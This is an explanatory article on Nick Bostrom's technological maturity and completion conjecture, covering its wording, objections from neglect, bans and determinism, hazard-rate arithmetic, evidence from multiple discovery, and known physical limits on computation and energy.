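# Technological maturity and the technological completion conjecture

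## What is technological maturity, and what does the completion conjecture claim?

A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. The technological completion conjecture is the claim that, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, someone will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Both ideas come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They matter mostly to people who think about the very long term, since a civilization with little left to invent would be in a different position from every society in history.

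Bostrom used the idea of technological maturity before he formally defined it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he described a "posthuman" stage at which humankind has most of the capabilities that people can already show to be compatible with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. He called this a "mature stage of technological development", and *The Simulation Argument*, a popular version of the paper, calls the posthuman civilizations "technologically mature". He stated the completion conjecture in an essay that he circulated as a draft in 2007 and published in 2009, and he formally defined maturity in 2013. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would give life meaning in a technologically mature world. In physics, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) uses the related term "maturity gap"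 for the distance between the energy that humanity's machines spend on an operation and the least that thermodynamics permits.

### The wording of the conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, leads up to the conjecture with something weaker. If technological development continues on a broad front, he writes, one might expect humanity to obtain *most* of the important basic capabilities that technology could give it. The bolder version changes "most" to "all". If "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". (Strictly, the original sentence names nobody who does the obtaining, which leaves room for whatever comes after humans.)

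The conjecture applies only if research does not effectively cease. Bostrom does not predict that research will continue, and he points out that a person could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before the work is complete. A nuclear war that ended civilization, for example, would not disprove the conjecture. He does not say how little research counts as effectively none. But if a world government permitted most science and permanently banned one technology, research would not have ceased, so the conjecture would be false if the banned technology were the only way to obtain some important capability.

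Bostrom says the conjecture could fail in two ways. People might neglect a technology they could have developed, or a technology might break no physical law and yet stay out of reach however long anyone works on it. He doubts that neglect would last, because another route may lead to the same capability, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The way one pours determines where the piles rise first, but eventually the box fills. The analogy illustrates the conjecture well, but it isn't evidence that research spreads the way sand does.

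Bostrom defines technology as all "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", meaning any know-how that helps people get things done and that they can pass on. This includes language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual for running meetings. Strictly speaking, a particular tractor is an artifact, and the technology is the information people need to build tractors. If institutions count, the conjecture covers ways of governing and cooperating as well as machines, so a civilization with perfect machines might still have important capabilities to discover, such as how to keep treaties.

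A technology is "possible" if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anybody knows how to build it. Any argument about what will happen must therefore start with what is possible. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on long-range predictions about AI, begins with whether a non-biological intelligence is feasible at all. It describes the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong sceptics who hold that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution. If they are right, machine intelligence is not a possible technology, and the completion conjecture implies nothing about it. For engineering questions, Bostrom prefers what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, or exploratory engineering, which uses established physics to work out which devices could exist before anyone can make them. Bostrom concedes that this method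 had produced no consensus on molecular manufacturing, the technology to which Drexler himself applied it.

The case of machine intelligence also shows why the conjecture is about capabilities and not inventions. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, Bostrom answers that even if the sceptics are right about machines, a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) might still come from biological evolution or modification. The basic capability here is thinking much better than people do, and any method that provides it counts. Halting ageing is likewise one capability, whether it is achieved with drugs or gene therapy. The conjecture therefore leaves plenty of room for accident in history. Bostrom grants that a re-run of the past might contain no Industrial Revolution, only slow, gradual invention. The conjecture is that such differences would not change which important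 capabilities people ended up with, though they might greatly change the dates.

"Important" is the loosest word in the conjecture, and Bostrom offers no test for it. The word is useful because it excludes trivial capabilities: perhaps nobody will ever discover the best way to carve a chess set from comet ice, and that would be no reason to give up the conjecture. But it also makes the conjecture harder to refute, because a defender can always decide that a missing capability was not important.

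### A stronger thesis under the same name

Later retellings have dropped some of these qualifiers. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, has a wiki entry titled *Technological completion conjecture*. According to its edit history, the first version kept Bostrom's phrase "important basic capabilities". An editor later replaced the phrase, and the entry now attributes to Bostrom the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics", still on the condition that research continues. The entry cites Bostrom's 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, but his slides for that talk repeat the 2009 sentence word for word.

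The difference matters because, without "important" and "basic", missing a single minor capability makes the thesis false, and there are a great many to miss. With 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from at each position, there are about 10<sup>130</sup> possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No civilization could try them all. If one of the untried proteins would do some minor job that nothing else does, and no theory identifies it, the wiki's thesis is false. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because it requires only the general ability to design and make proteins, plus whatever important things proteins can do.

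The wiki's wording also leaves out Bostrom's "material constraints". In the transcript of the 2014 talk, *crucial considerations*, he notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe seems to limit any civilization to a finite amount of reachable matter. A computer that needed more matter than that would break no law of physics, but nobody could build it. The wiki's thesis covers such a computer, while Bostrom's excludes it. A good objection to the wiki's version may therefore not apply to Bostrom's, and anyone who defends the wiki's version has to defend a stronger claim than he did.

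### What counts as maturity

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition. A civilization is technologically mature when its capabilities bring its economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be ...". Bostrom adds that "feasibly" means with as much time as needed and without a catastrophe that defeats the attempt.

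The 2013 definition refers to the real maximum, known or unknown, whereas the posthuman stage in Bostrom's 2003 simulation paper required only most of what people can *currently show* to be possible. The gap between them could be large because, as Bostrom noted, physics has no "theory of everything" yet, so it is hard to be confident in any upper bound on an advanced civilization's computing power. A society might do everything that can be shown to be possible with present-day physics and still be far from mature. It might also be mature and have no way to be sure of it.

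Technological maturity depends on a civilization's capabilities rather than its resources. Bostrom expects a newly mature civilization to hold one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would then need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could ever reach.

Maturity and completion do not entail each other, although writers often treat them as one idea. Maturity only requires being "close to the maximum", so a civilization could be mature but never obtain some important capability, in which case the conjecture would be false. The conjecture could also hold without maturity if there are infinitely many important capabilities. Humanity might then obtain each of them at some date but never have them all, and its productivity might rise forever with no maximum to be close to. Bostrom's box of sand excludes this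 case by assumption, because the box has a finite volume.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom uses technological maturity to classify existential risks, which are threats of the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. *Human extinction* means dying out before maturity, and *permanent stagnation* means surviving without ever reaching it. In a *flawed realization*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably bad. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. Unlike the first two categories, which depend only on facts, the last two also require a value judgment.

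### Having a capability without using it

Bostrom says in *The Future of Humanity* that a civilization may obtain a capability and never use it. His definition of maturity is looser still, since in a note to the 2013 paper he counts a capability as available if the civilization could easily and quickly develop and deploy it should it decide to. A society of superintelligent machines could therefore be mature with many inventions still unmade, provided it could make them at short notice.

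His simulation argument shows how far apart having and using can be. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers have already sketched, might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, so the whole simulation would take at most about a millionth of its capacity for one second. The argument then gives arrival and use separate variables. Let *f*<sub>P</sub> be the fraction of civilizations at humanity's level that reach the posthuman stage, *f*<sub>I</sub> the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and *N*<sub>I</sub> the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

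*f*<sub>sim</sub> = *f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N*<sub>I</sub> / (*f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N*<sub>I</sub> + 1).

Because *N*<sub>I</sub> would be enormous, this fraction is close to 1 unless *f*<sub>P</sub> or *f*<sub>I</sub> is close to zero. If *f*<sub>I</sub> is close to zero, mature civilizations could run these simulations using almost none of their resources, but practically none of them do, perhaps because they think it wrong or have laws against it. The completion conjecture is not evidence against this case, because it only predicts what civilizations will be able to do.

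### Four claims that need separate arguments

People who write about the far future of technology often fail to distinguish four claims: that there is a ceiling on what technology can do, that a civilization can reach it, that some civilization will reach it, and that reaching it is good, or at least safe. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), a model of how advanced species might spread through the universe, assumes the first three and adds that full mastery of physics comes within a short time, so that every expanding species is already at the ceiling. This is fair as an openly stated modelling assumption, but it should not be taken as background knowledge, because a reasonable person could accept any one of these claims and reject the next.

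Even if technological capability has a ceiling, it might be impossible to get near it. The last stretch may require very complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody can build by trial and error or from parts tested one at a time. Bostrom considers this possibility for a lower threshold, the point at which technology radically changes the human condition. He finds it unlikely there, because the barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once. His argument is weaker for maturity itself, which requires a higher level of capability and may be reachable by fewer routes.

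How advanced mature technology would be is a separate question. According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrials, technology would eventually reach a fundamental limit, and civilizations elsewhere may have only "fairly mundane" technology. On that view, technological maturity is attainable but would allow less than one might hope.

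One can also consistently think that humanity could reach technological maturity but never will. It might die out first, or a stable world regime might stop research for good. Bostrom thinks such a halt would be hard to bring about, because the will to stop would have to arise somehow, extend to every country and underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years or more. In the 2013 paper he suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation of its subjects might keep such a regime in place. Both are advanced technologies, so the regime would need considerable technological progress before it stopped research.

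Finally, a person can be sure that maturity is coming and still dread it. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization is a future in which intelligent machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness. The civilization would be immensely rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. He writes "technological development" instead of "progress" so as not to assume that the growth of technological powers makes things better.

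## Would every possible capability eventually be obtained?

The completion conjecture would be false if some important capability were too hard for anyone ever to obtain, or if people could obtain it but never did. Bostrom answers both objections, but his answer to the second depends much more on what people choose to do.

### Difficulty

Bostrom argues that even a very difficult problem will eventually be solved if it can be divided into steps that people can manage. A large number of steps only makes the work take longer. He asks people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon, and whether they think it would still be missing in 200 years, or in 10,000.

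This argument assumes that engineers can take the steps one at a time and keep the ones that worked. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, and each attempt to make a part has a 90% chance of success. If engineers can test each part separately, they need about 1,100 attempts in all. But if they can only test the finished machine, and one bad part destroys all the others without showing which part failed, each machine has a 0.9<sup>1000</sup> chance of working, which is less than 1 in 10<sup>45</sup>. The parts are no harder to make in the second case, but for practical purposes nobody will ever build the machine.

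Bostrom grants an exception for very complex systems that tolerate no errors. In support, he cites *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that efforts to make complex systems safer often backfire because each safety mechanism adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Adding guards to a site, for example, gives an attacker more people to try to recruit. But Perrow wrote about systems that people had built. A power station that occasionally has accidents still generates power, so his argument would need to be far stronger to show that some capability is out of reach.

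Bostrom's main reply is that such a barrier would have to block every route at once. This works when one open route is enough, but not for the completion conjecture, which requires an open route to *every* important capability. The conjecture would be false if even one important capability could be provided only by an untestable machine. Bostrom gives no example of such a capability, and it is hard to think of one, partly because engineers can often test a small version or a simulation first. But nobody has shown that none exist.

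### How long is "eventually"?

Neglect is easier to think about with a little mathematics. Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate of a capability: the chance per year that somebody obtains it at time *t*, given that nobody has obtained it yet. Over a very short time d*t*, the chance that it is still missing shrinks by a factor of 1 − *h*(*t*) d*t*. Multiplying all these factors together from now until time *T* gives the chance that it is missing throughout, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody has obtained it:

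*P*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *h*(*t*) d*t*).

If a capability that hardly anyone works on has a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the integral of that rate over 1,000 years is 1, so the chance of obtaining the capability in that time is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 63%. After 10,000 years the integral is 10 and the chance is over 99.99%. Defenders of the conjecture usually have this situation in mind, where waiting long enough makes the capability almost certain to be obtained.

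If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves every 500 years as people lose interest, its integral over all future time is 0.001 × 500 / ln 2, or about 0.72. The chance that anyone *ever* obtains the capability is then only about 51%, and it has already reached 42% after 1,000 years.

The hazard rate can fall over time, but the chance of obtaining a capability approaches 100% only if the rate falls slowly enough that its integral grows without limit. A rate that drops to half its initial value after 500 years, a third after 1,000 and a quarter after 1,500 would meet this condition, although the chance would take about five million years to reach 99%. Bostrom makes the same point about a civilization that keeps collapsing and recovering, which will break out of the cycle with probability one unless its chance of doing so shrinks to zero quickly enough.

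The conjecture is harder to satisfy because it requires people to obtain all important capabilities. Suppose there are ten, each with the halving rate and independent of the others. The chance that people ever obtain all ten is about 0.1%. With the constant rate, a long list only takes some extra time. Real capabilities are not independent, since work on one often helps with another, but the example shows how quickly a modest chance of permanently neglecting each one compounds as the list grows.

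Bostrom's claim that a "tiny effort" will one day be enough assumes that general progress makes neglected capabilities easier to obtain at least as fast as people lose interest in them. A capability's hazard rate is roughly the effort people make multiplied by the chance of success per unit of effort. If effort halves every 500 years while better instruments and understanding double the chance of success per unit in the same time, the hazard rate stays constant and the capability almost certainly arrives. The assumption seems plausible as long as general progress is quick, but it doesn't help if effort is exactly zero or general progress becomes very slow. The conjecture therefore requires that research never stop entirely and that it not decline too quickly.

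Some capabilities may also never be obtained because time or resources run out. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development* (2024), a chapter on controlling technology, notes that intelligent life has access to finite resources, because the universe is expanding, and probably to finite time, because protons are likely to decay. He adds that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this an "uninteresting complaint" against the conjecture, because what matters is whether an advanced civilization could obtain a missing capability if somebody wanted it. This is a fair reply about unbuilt machines, but it is less convincing about discoveries that nobody knows enough to want.

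### What multiple discovery shows

The most popular historical evidence for the conjecture is that different people often discover the same thing independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He cited a list of some 150 cases compiled in 1922 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. Merton also noticed that scholars had been independently rediscovering the importance of multiple discovery for at least a century and a half.

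In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The legal scholar Mark Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Bell had not yet got his invention to work when he filed.

But a list of successes cannot show how often duplication happens. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a risk of around 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, more than one team independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. The figure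 for patents was far lower. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which is 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million applications it granted.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years. He concludes that most individual papers and patents have no backup. But Bostrom is concerned with much longer periods. At a constant 2% a year, the chance that an idea is still missing after 1,000 years is about 1 in 600 million. Clancy also considers a rate of 0.1%, at which a dropped idea would almost certainly stay dropped for 20 years. Yet at that rate, as calculated earlier, the chance of someone obtaining it within 10,000 years is over 99.99%. His evidence is therefore fairly favorable to the completion conjecture, even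 though it suggests that science is unlikely to replace a lost idea soon.

This assumes that the chance of finding a missed idea stays constant. As Clancy says, it might rise as people fill in the knowledge around the idea, or fall as science moves on to other things. Twenty years of data on papers is not enough to determine what happens over 10,000 years.

Important ideas do seem to have higher rates of discovery. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) also finds that multiple invention was extremely common among about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. Clancy calculates that an important idea with a 10% chance of discovery each year has just a 12% chance of going undiscovered for 20 years. He compares human knowledge to a tree whose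 trunk is robust while the positions of its twigs are not. The conjecture is mostly about the trunk, since it concerns only important basic capabilities.

The exceptions are important ideas whose importance nobody could see beforehand. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, the next may not come along for a very long time. This weakens a common argument that trying to block research is futile, because the argument depends on people seeing what the research promises. Bostrom sets out the argument and then questions it in a passage of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the forum post *Differential technological development* discusses. He says scientists and their public advocates argue that the more powerful the capabilities a line of development promises, the surer it is that somebody will pursue it.

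Periods when scientists lost contact with one another provide another test. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. According to research that Clancy describes, the two sides' topics then drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had already studied extensively. Research therefore does depend on the path it takes over a few decades. The conjecture is that this dependence fades over time, but these cases were too short to show whether it does.

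### Lost, unwanted and forbidden technologies

There have been longer gaps too. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), mentions a Greek analogue computer from the second century BC, after which nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. People also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. His best example is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a straight road over sixty miles long, but nobody there used wheels for transport before the Spanish came. Drago argues that the lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, because people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows.

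These cases show that a useful capability can be within reach for many centuries without being obtained, but not that this can continue forever. A gap of 1,500 years is about what one would expect if the chance of obtaining the capability were a little under 0.1% a year, and those societies had far fewer people working on technology than there are today. The evidence is biased, though, because historians mostly know that a technique was lost only if somebody later recovered it or found its remains. Techniques that vanished completely, and ones that nobody ever thought of, leave no record.

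Deliberate bans have a mixed history. Sandberg's examples of failed restrictions include those on margarine, which Canada prohibited from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and strong encryption, which the US government tried to contain in the 1990s but which spread anyway as portable computer code. Decades of laws against recreational drugs have hindered scientific research on them more than their production. More successful bans include a 1977 convention against military weather modification and a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, although militarily useful weather modification still doesn't exist. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the ban has held simply because very few people want to clone themselves.

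He finds that all the bans he studied had gaps, but that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved.

The more groups that could break a ban, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose 100 groups independently decide whether to go ahead with something that everyone would be better off without. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 500 groups, it is over 99%. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse, and Sandberg counts it as support for the conjecture. The support is weaker when the groups share information or can stop one another.

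People sometimes turn down a technology even when it is very valuable. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of such cases from the research group AI Impacts, includes geoengineering, which it estimates would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. It also includes trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which it estimates would have been worth a similar sum in total for COVID-19. These are good counterexamples to the idea that people always pursue valuable technologies, but much weaker ones to the conjecture. Researchers know how to run such a trial, and countries that turned against nuclear power could still build reactors, so in both cases the capability exists and people chose not to use it. Geoengineering is a stronger case, because opposition has inhibited the experiments needed to develop it. But it was proposed only in 1974, and fifty years is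 a short delay when the conjecture is about what is eventually obtained.

### Technological determinism

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course that human choices cannot much alter. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job, and they use the claim to argue that full automation is coming anyway. Besides multiple discovery, they point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who after more than 10,000 years apart both had irrigation, currency, the concept of zero and cities built on street grids.

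Neither this view nor the completion conjecture implies the other, though people often confuse them. Bostrom allows the order, dates and methods to vary enormously, as long as all the important capabilities are eventually obtained. A determinist could think that history has only one possible course and that some important capability is never obtained along it.

That is why much of the criticism of determinism does not count against the conjecture. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years when it could not compete with coal, and now it can, so people evidently can change which technology comes first. He is right, and Barnett and colleagues' claim about order looks much too strong. But Bostrom could agree with all of this, because inventions can arrive in a different order and still all arrive eventually.

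When Barnett and colleagues discuss bans, they also retreat to a narrower claim, that people cannot forgo technologies with quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They acknowledge that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Drago objects that this makes the position unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a missing technology wasn't decisive or that not enough time has passed.

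This objection does weaken Bostrom's position, because the words "important" and "eventually" also let him dismiss a missing capability as unimportant or say that it has yet to arrive. The best response is to argue about hazard rates, meaning the chance that a missing capability will be obtained in a given period. Nobody can observe that a capability will never arrive, but researchers can observe whether neglected ideas become easier to find as the surrounding knowledge grows, and whether interest in them dies out faster than that. If interest usually dies out faster, researchers would have reason to doubt the conjecture without waiting indefinitely.

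A stronger condition also makes the claim safer. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, assumes that people will realize any technology physics permits, provided that they invest sufficient resources. This is much easier to believe, but it leaves out the harder question of whether people would invest enough in each technology. Bostrom's condition is only that research in general continues, so he has to explain why enough of it would ever reach neglected areas.

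### If a regime stops research

Everything so far depends on research continuing. A sufficiently stable world government might end it, and Bostrom thinks the resulting plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapse and recovery, because nothing has to change during a plateau.

The hazard formula also applies to the regime. If it has a constant 0.1% chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. But if that annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every 500 years, the regime has about a 49% chance of lasting forever. A regime that is vulnerable at first could therefore still impose a permanent halt if its risk of falling declines fast enough.

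Such a halt would not refute the conjecture, because it would make the conjecture's condition false. But this also makes the conjecture less useful as a forecast, since anyone who predicts that humanity will obtain all the important capabilities also has to argue that no regime of this kind will arise and last.

A regime that banned one important capability but let other research continue would threaten the conjecture if it could maintain the ban. This would probably get harder over time, because advances in permitted fields would make the forbidden work cheaper and easier to hide. Sandberg finds that bans fail under these conditions. To maintain the ban, the regime might have to forbid neighbouring fields too, and then the fields next to those, until very little research was left.

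## How much computation and energy does known physics allow?

Bostrom compared research to pouring sand into a box of finite size. Computation and energy are the easiest cases for checking whether the box is finite. Known physics limits how much anyone can compute with a given amount of energy and how much energy anyone could ever reach. Some of these limits are theorems that only undiscovered physics could overturn, while others depend on assumptions about what engineers can build.

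### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell could be in either of two states before the reset and in only one afterwards, so its entropy (a measure of how many microscopic states a system could be in) falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, they do so by absorbing heat of at least

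*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit erased, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics and is about as secure as anything in physics. A modern transistor loses about 10<sup>−16</sup> joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times this minimum, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025).

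### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. To perform an operation, a computer normally moves from one state to an orthogonal one, meaning a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this move takes at least π*ħ*/(2*E*), where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds.

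The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies *E*<sub>n</sub>, each with a probability *p*<sub>n</sub>. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *p*<sub>n</sub> exp(−*iE*<sub>n</sub>*t*/*ħ*),

and the two are orthogonal when *S* = 0. For any *x* of zero or more, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Putting *x* = *E*<sub>n</sub>*t*/*ħ* and averaging over all the energies gives

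Re *S* ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/π*ħ* + (2/π) Im *S*.

If *S* is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/π*ħ*. So *t* is at least π*ħ*/2*E*, and the system can make at most 2*E*/π*ħ* changes per second, or 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> for each joule. Only a system that flips back and forth between two states can reach that rate. Margolus and Levitin found that a system moving through a long cycle of different states can change at most half as fast.

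Further assumptions are needed to treat this as a limit on computing speed, as physicists often do, including Reilly and Lloyd. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system that can perform any number of logical steps while passing through only about three orthogonal states. The system is spread over many stages of the calculation at once, so each step changes its overall state very little. The ratio of its speed to its energy grows in proportion to the number of steps, with no upper limit. Jordan concludes that a real speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast signals travel. The theorem still holds, but 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second is better seen as a benchmark for ordinary designs than as a proven maximum.

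The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius *R* containing total energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. His argument uses black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. If somebody lowers an object into a black hole as gently as possible, the hole's entropy rises by only 2π*kRE*/*ħc*. An object with more entropy than that would make the total fall, which would break the second law. The argument assumes that the second law applies to black holes, which nobody has tested, although physicists have since proved a version of the bound for weak gravity.

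### A computer that weighs one kilogram

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd combined these limits to describe the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all its mass as energy, it would have 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules (from *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>), enough for 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Spreading the energy over more logic gates would not change the total rate, because each gate would run proportionally slower.

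Lloyd calculated the computer's memory from the greatest entropy that this much energy could have in a litre. This gives about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, with the computer's contents at about 600 million kelvin. Bekenstein's formula sets a limit of around 10<sup>42</sup> bits for the same space, far more than ordinary matter or radiation could store. Only a black hole reaches that limit, and a one-kilogram black hole could store just 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits because its radius would be so small.

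The speed of light limits how the parts can work together. Each bit in the litre-sized machine could flip about 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, or roughly ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine. The computer would therefore be much faster at calculations that split into independent pieces than at those where each step needs the result of the last. Ordinary chips already face this problem, since light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of a modern AI chip.

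Getting rid of errors is harder still. Lloyd calculated that the machine could make no more than about one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations, because it could not radiate erroneous bits away any faster. Even at that rate, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, would have to flow through a machine the size of a milk carton. Lloyd thinks that packaging alone makes the limit unlikely to be reached.

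Lloyd's more modest design stores one bit on each nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and uses normal electromagnetic forces for the logic. It would perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. This still assumes near-perfect control of 10<sup>25</sup> nuclei, but it doesn't require the computer to operate as a continuous explosion. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers his maximum by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial, but there is no accepted theory of quantum gravity to settle this.

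### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could avoid it. Most logic gates erase information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A NOT gate erases nothing, because you can always work out the input from the output.

The Toffoli gate computes AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs, and it flips the third bit only when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, which pass through unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that such reversible steps are enough for any computation. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to undo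 the intermediate results instead of erasing them. In principle, it then needs energy only to prepare the blank memory that holds the answer.

A reversible program does not automatically save energy, because logical reversibility does not imply thermodynamic reversibility (*Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, 2026). The hardware also has to avoid friction, leaks and sudden jumps in voltage. Engineers try to do this with adiabatic circuits, which move electric charge slowly and recover most of it afterwards. These circuits lose less energy when they switch more slowly. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) reports savings of about tenfold in simulations and fivefold in measurements on a real circuit. These savings are useful but tiny compared with the factor of 35,000 between a modern transistor and Landauer's limit.

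Errors also prevent the energy use from falling to zero. If each operation has a small probability *ε* of error, it adds about *ε* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) bits of disorder, which the computer must eventually erase, using at least Landauer's minimum energy per bit. Reilly and Lloyd point out that this energy therefore grows with the length of the calculation, however low the error rate. With one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations, the computer must make about 3.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> erasures per operation. A joule at room temperature could then be enough for around 10<sup>29</sup> operations instead of 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Reversible computing thus enormously raises the limit on operations per joule, and a lower error rate would raise it further, but the limit remains finite for any error rate above zero.

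Quantum computers are reversible apart from measurement and error correction, but error correction can make them overheat. It produces heat, which causes more errors, which require more correction. *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2024) finds that a quantum computer avoids this runaway heating only if its cooling exceeds a certain threshold.

### Energy from the Sun

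Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, or 19 trillion times as much. That sounds inexhaustible, but exponential growth would exhaust it fairly soon. Energy use that grows 2.3% a year rises almost tenfold in a century, since 1.023<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.7. The time it takes to reach the Sun's whole output is

ln(1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup>) / ln(1.023) ≈ 1,340 years.

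At 1% a year it would take about 3,100 years. Energy growth could stop long before then, so neither figure is a forecast. The calculation shows that, at least near one star, growth at familiar rates can't last for even a small fraction of the time humans have existed.

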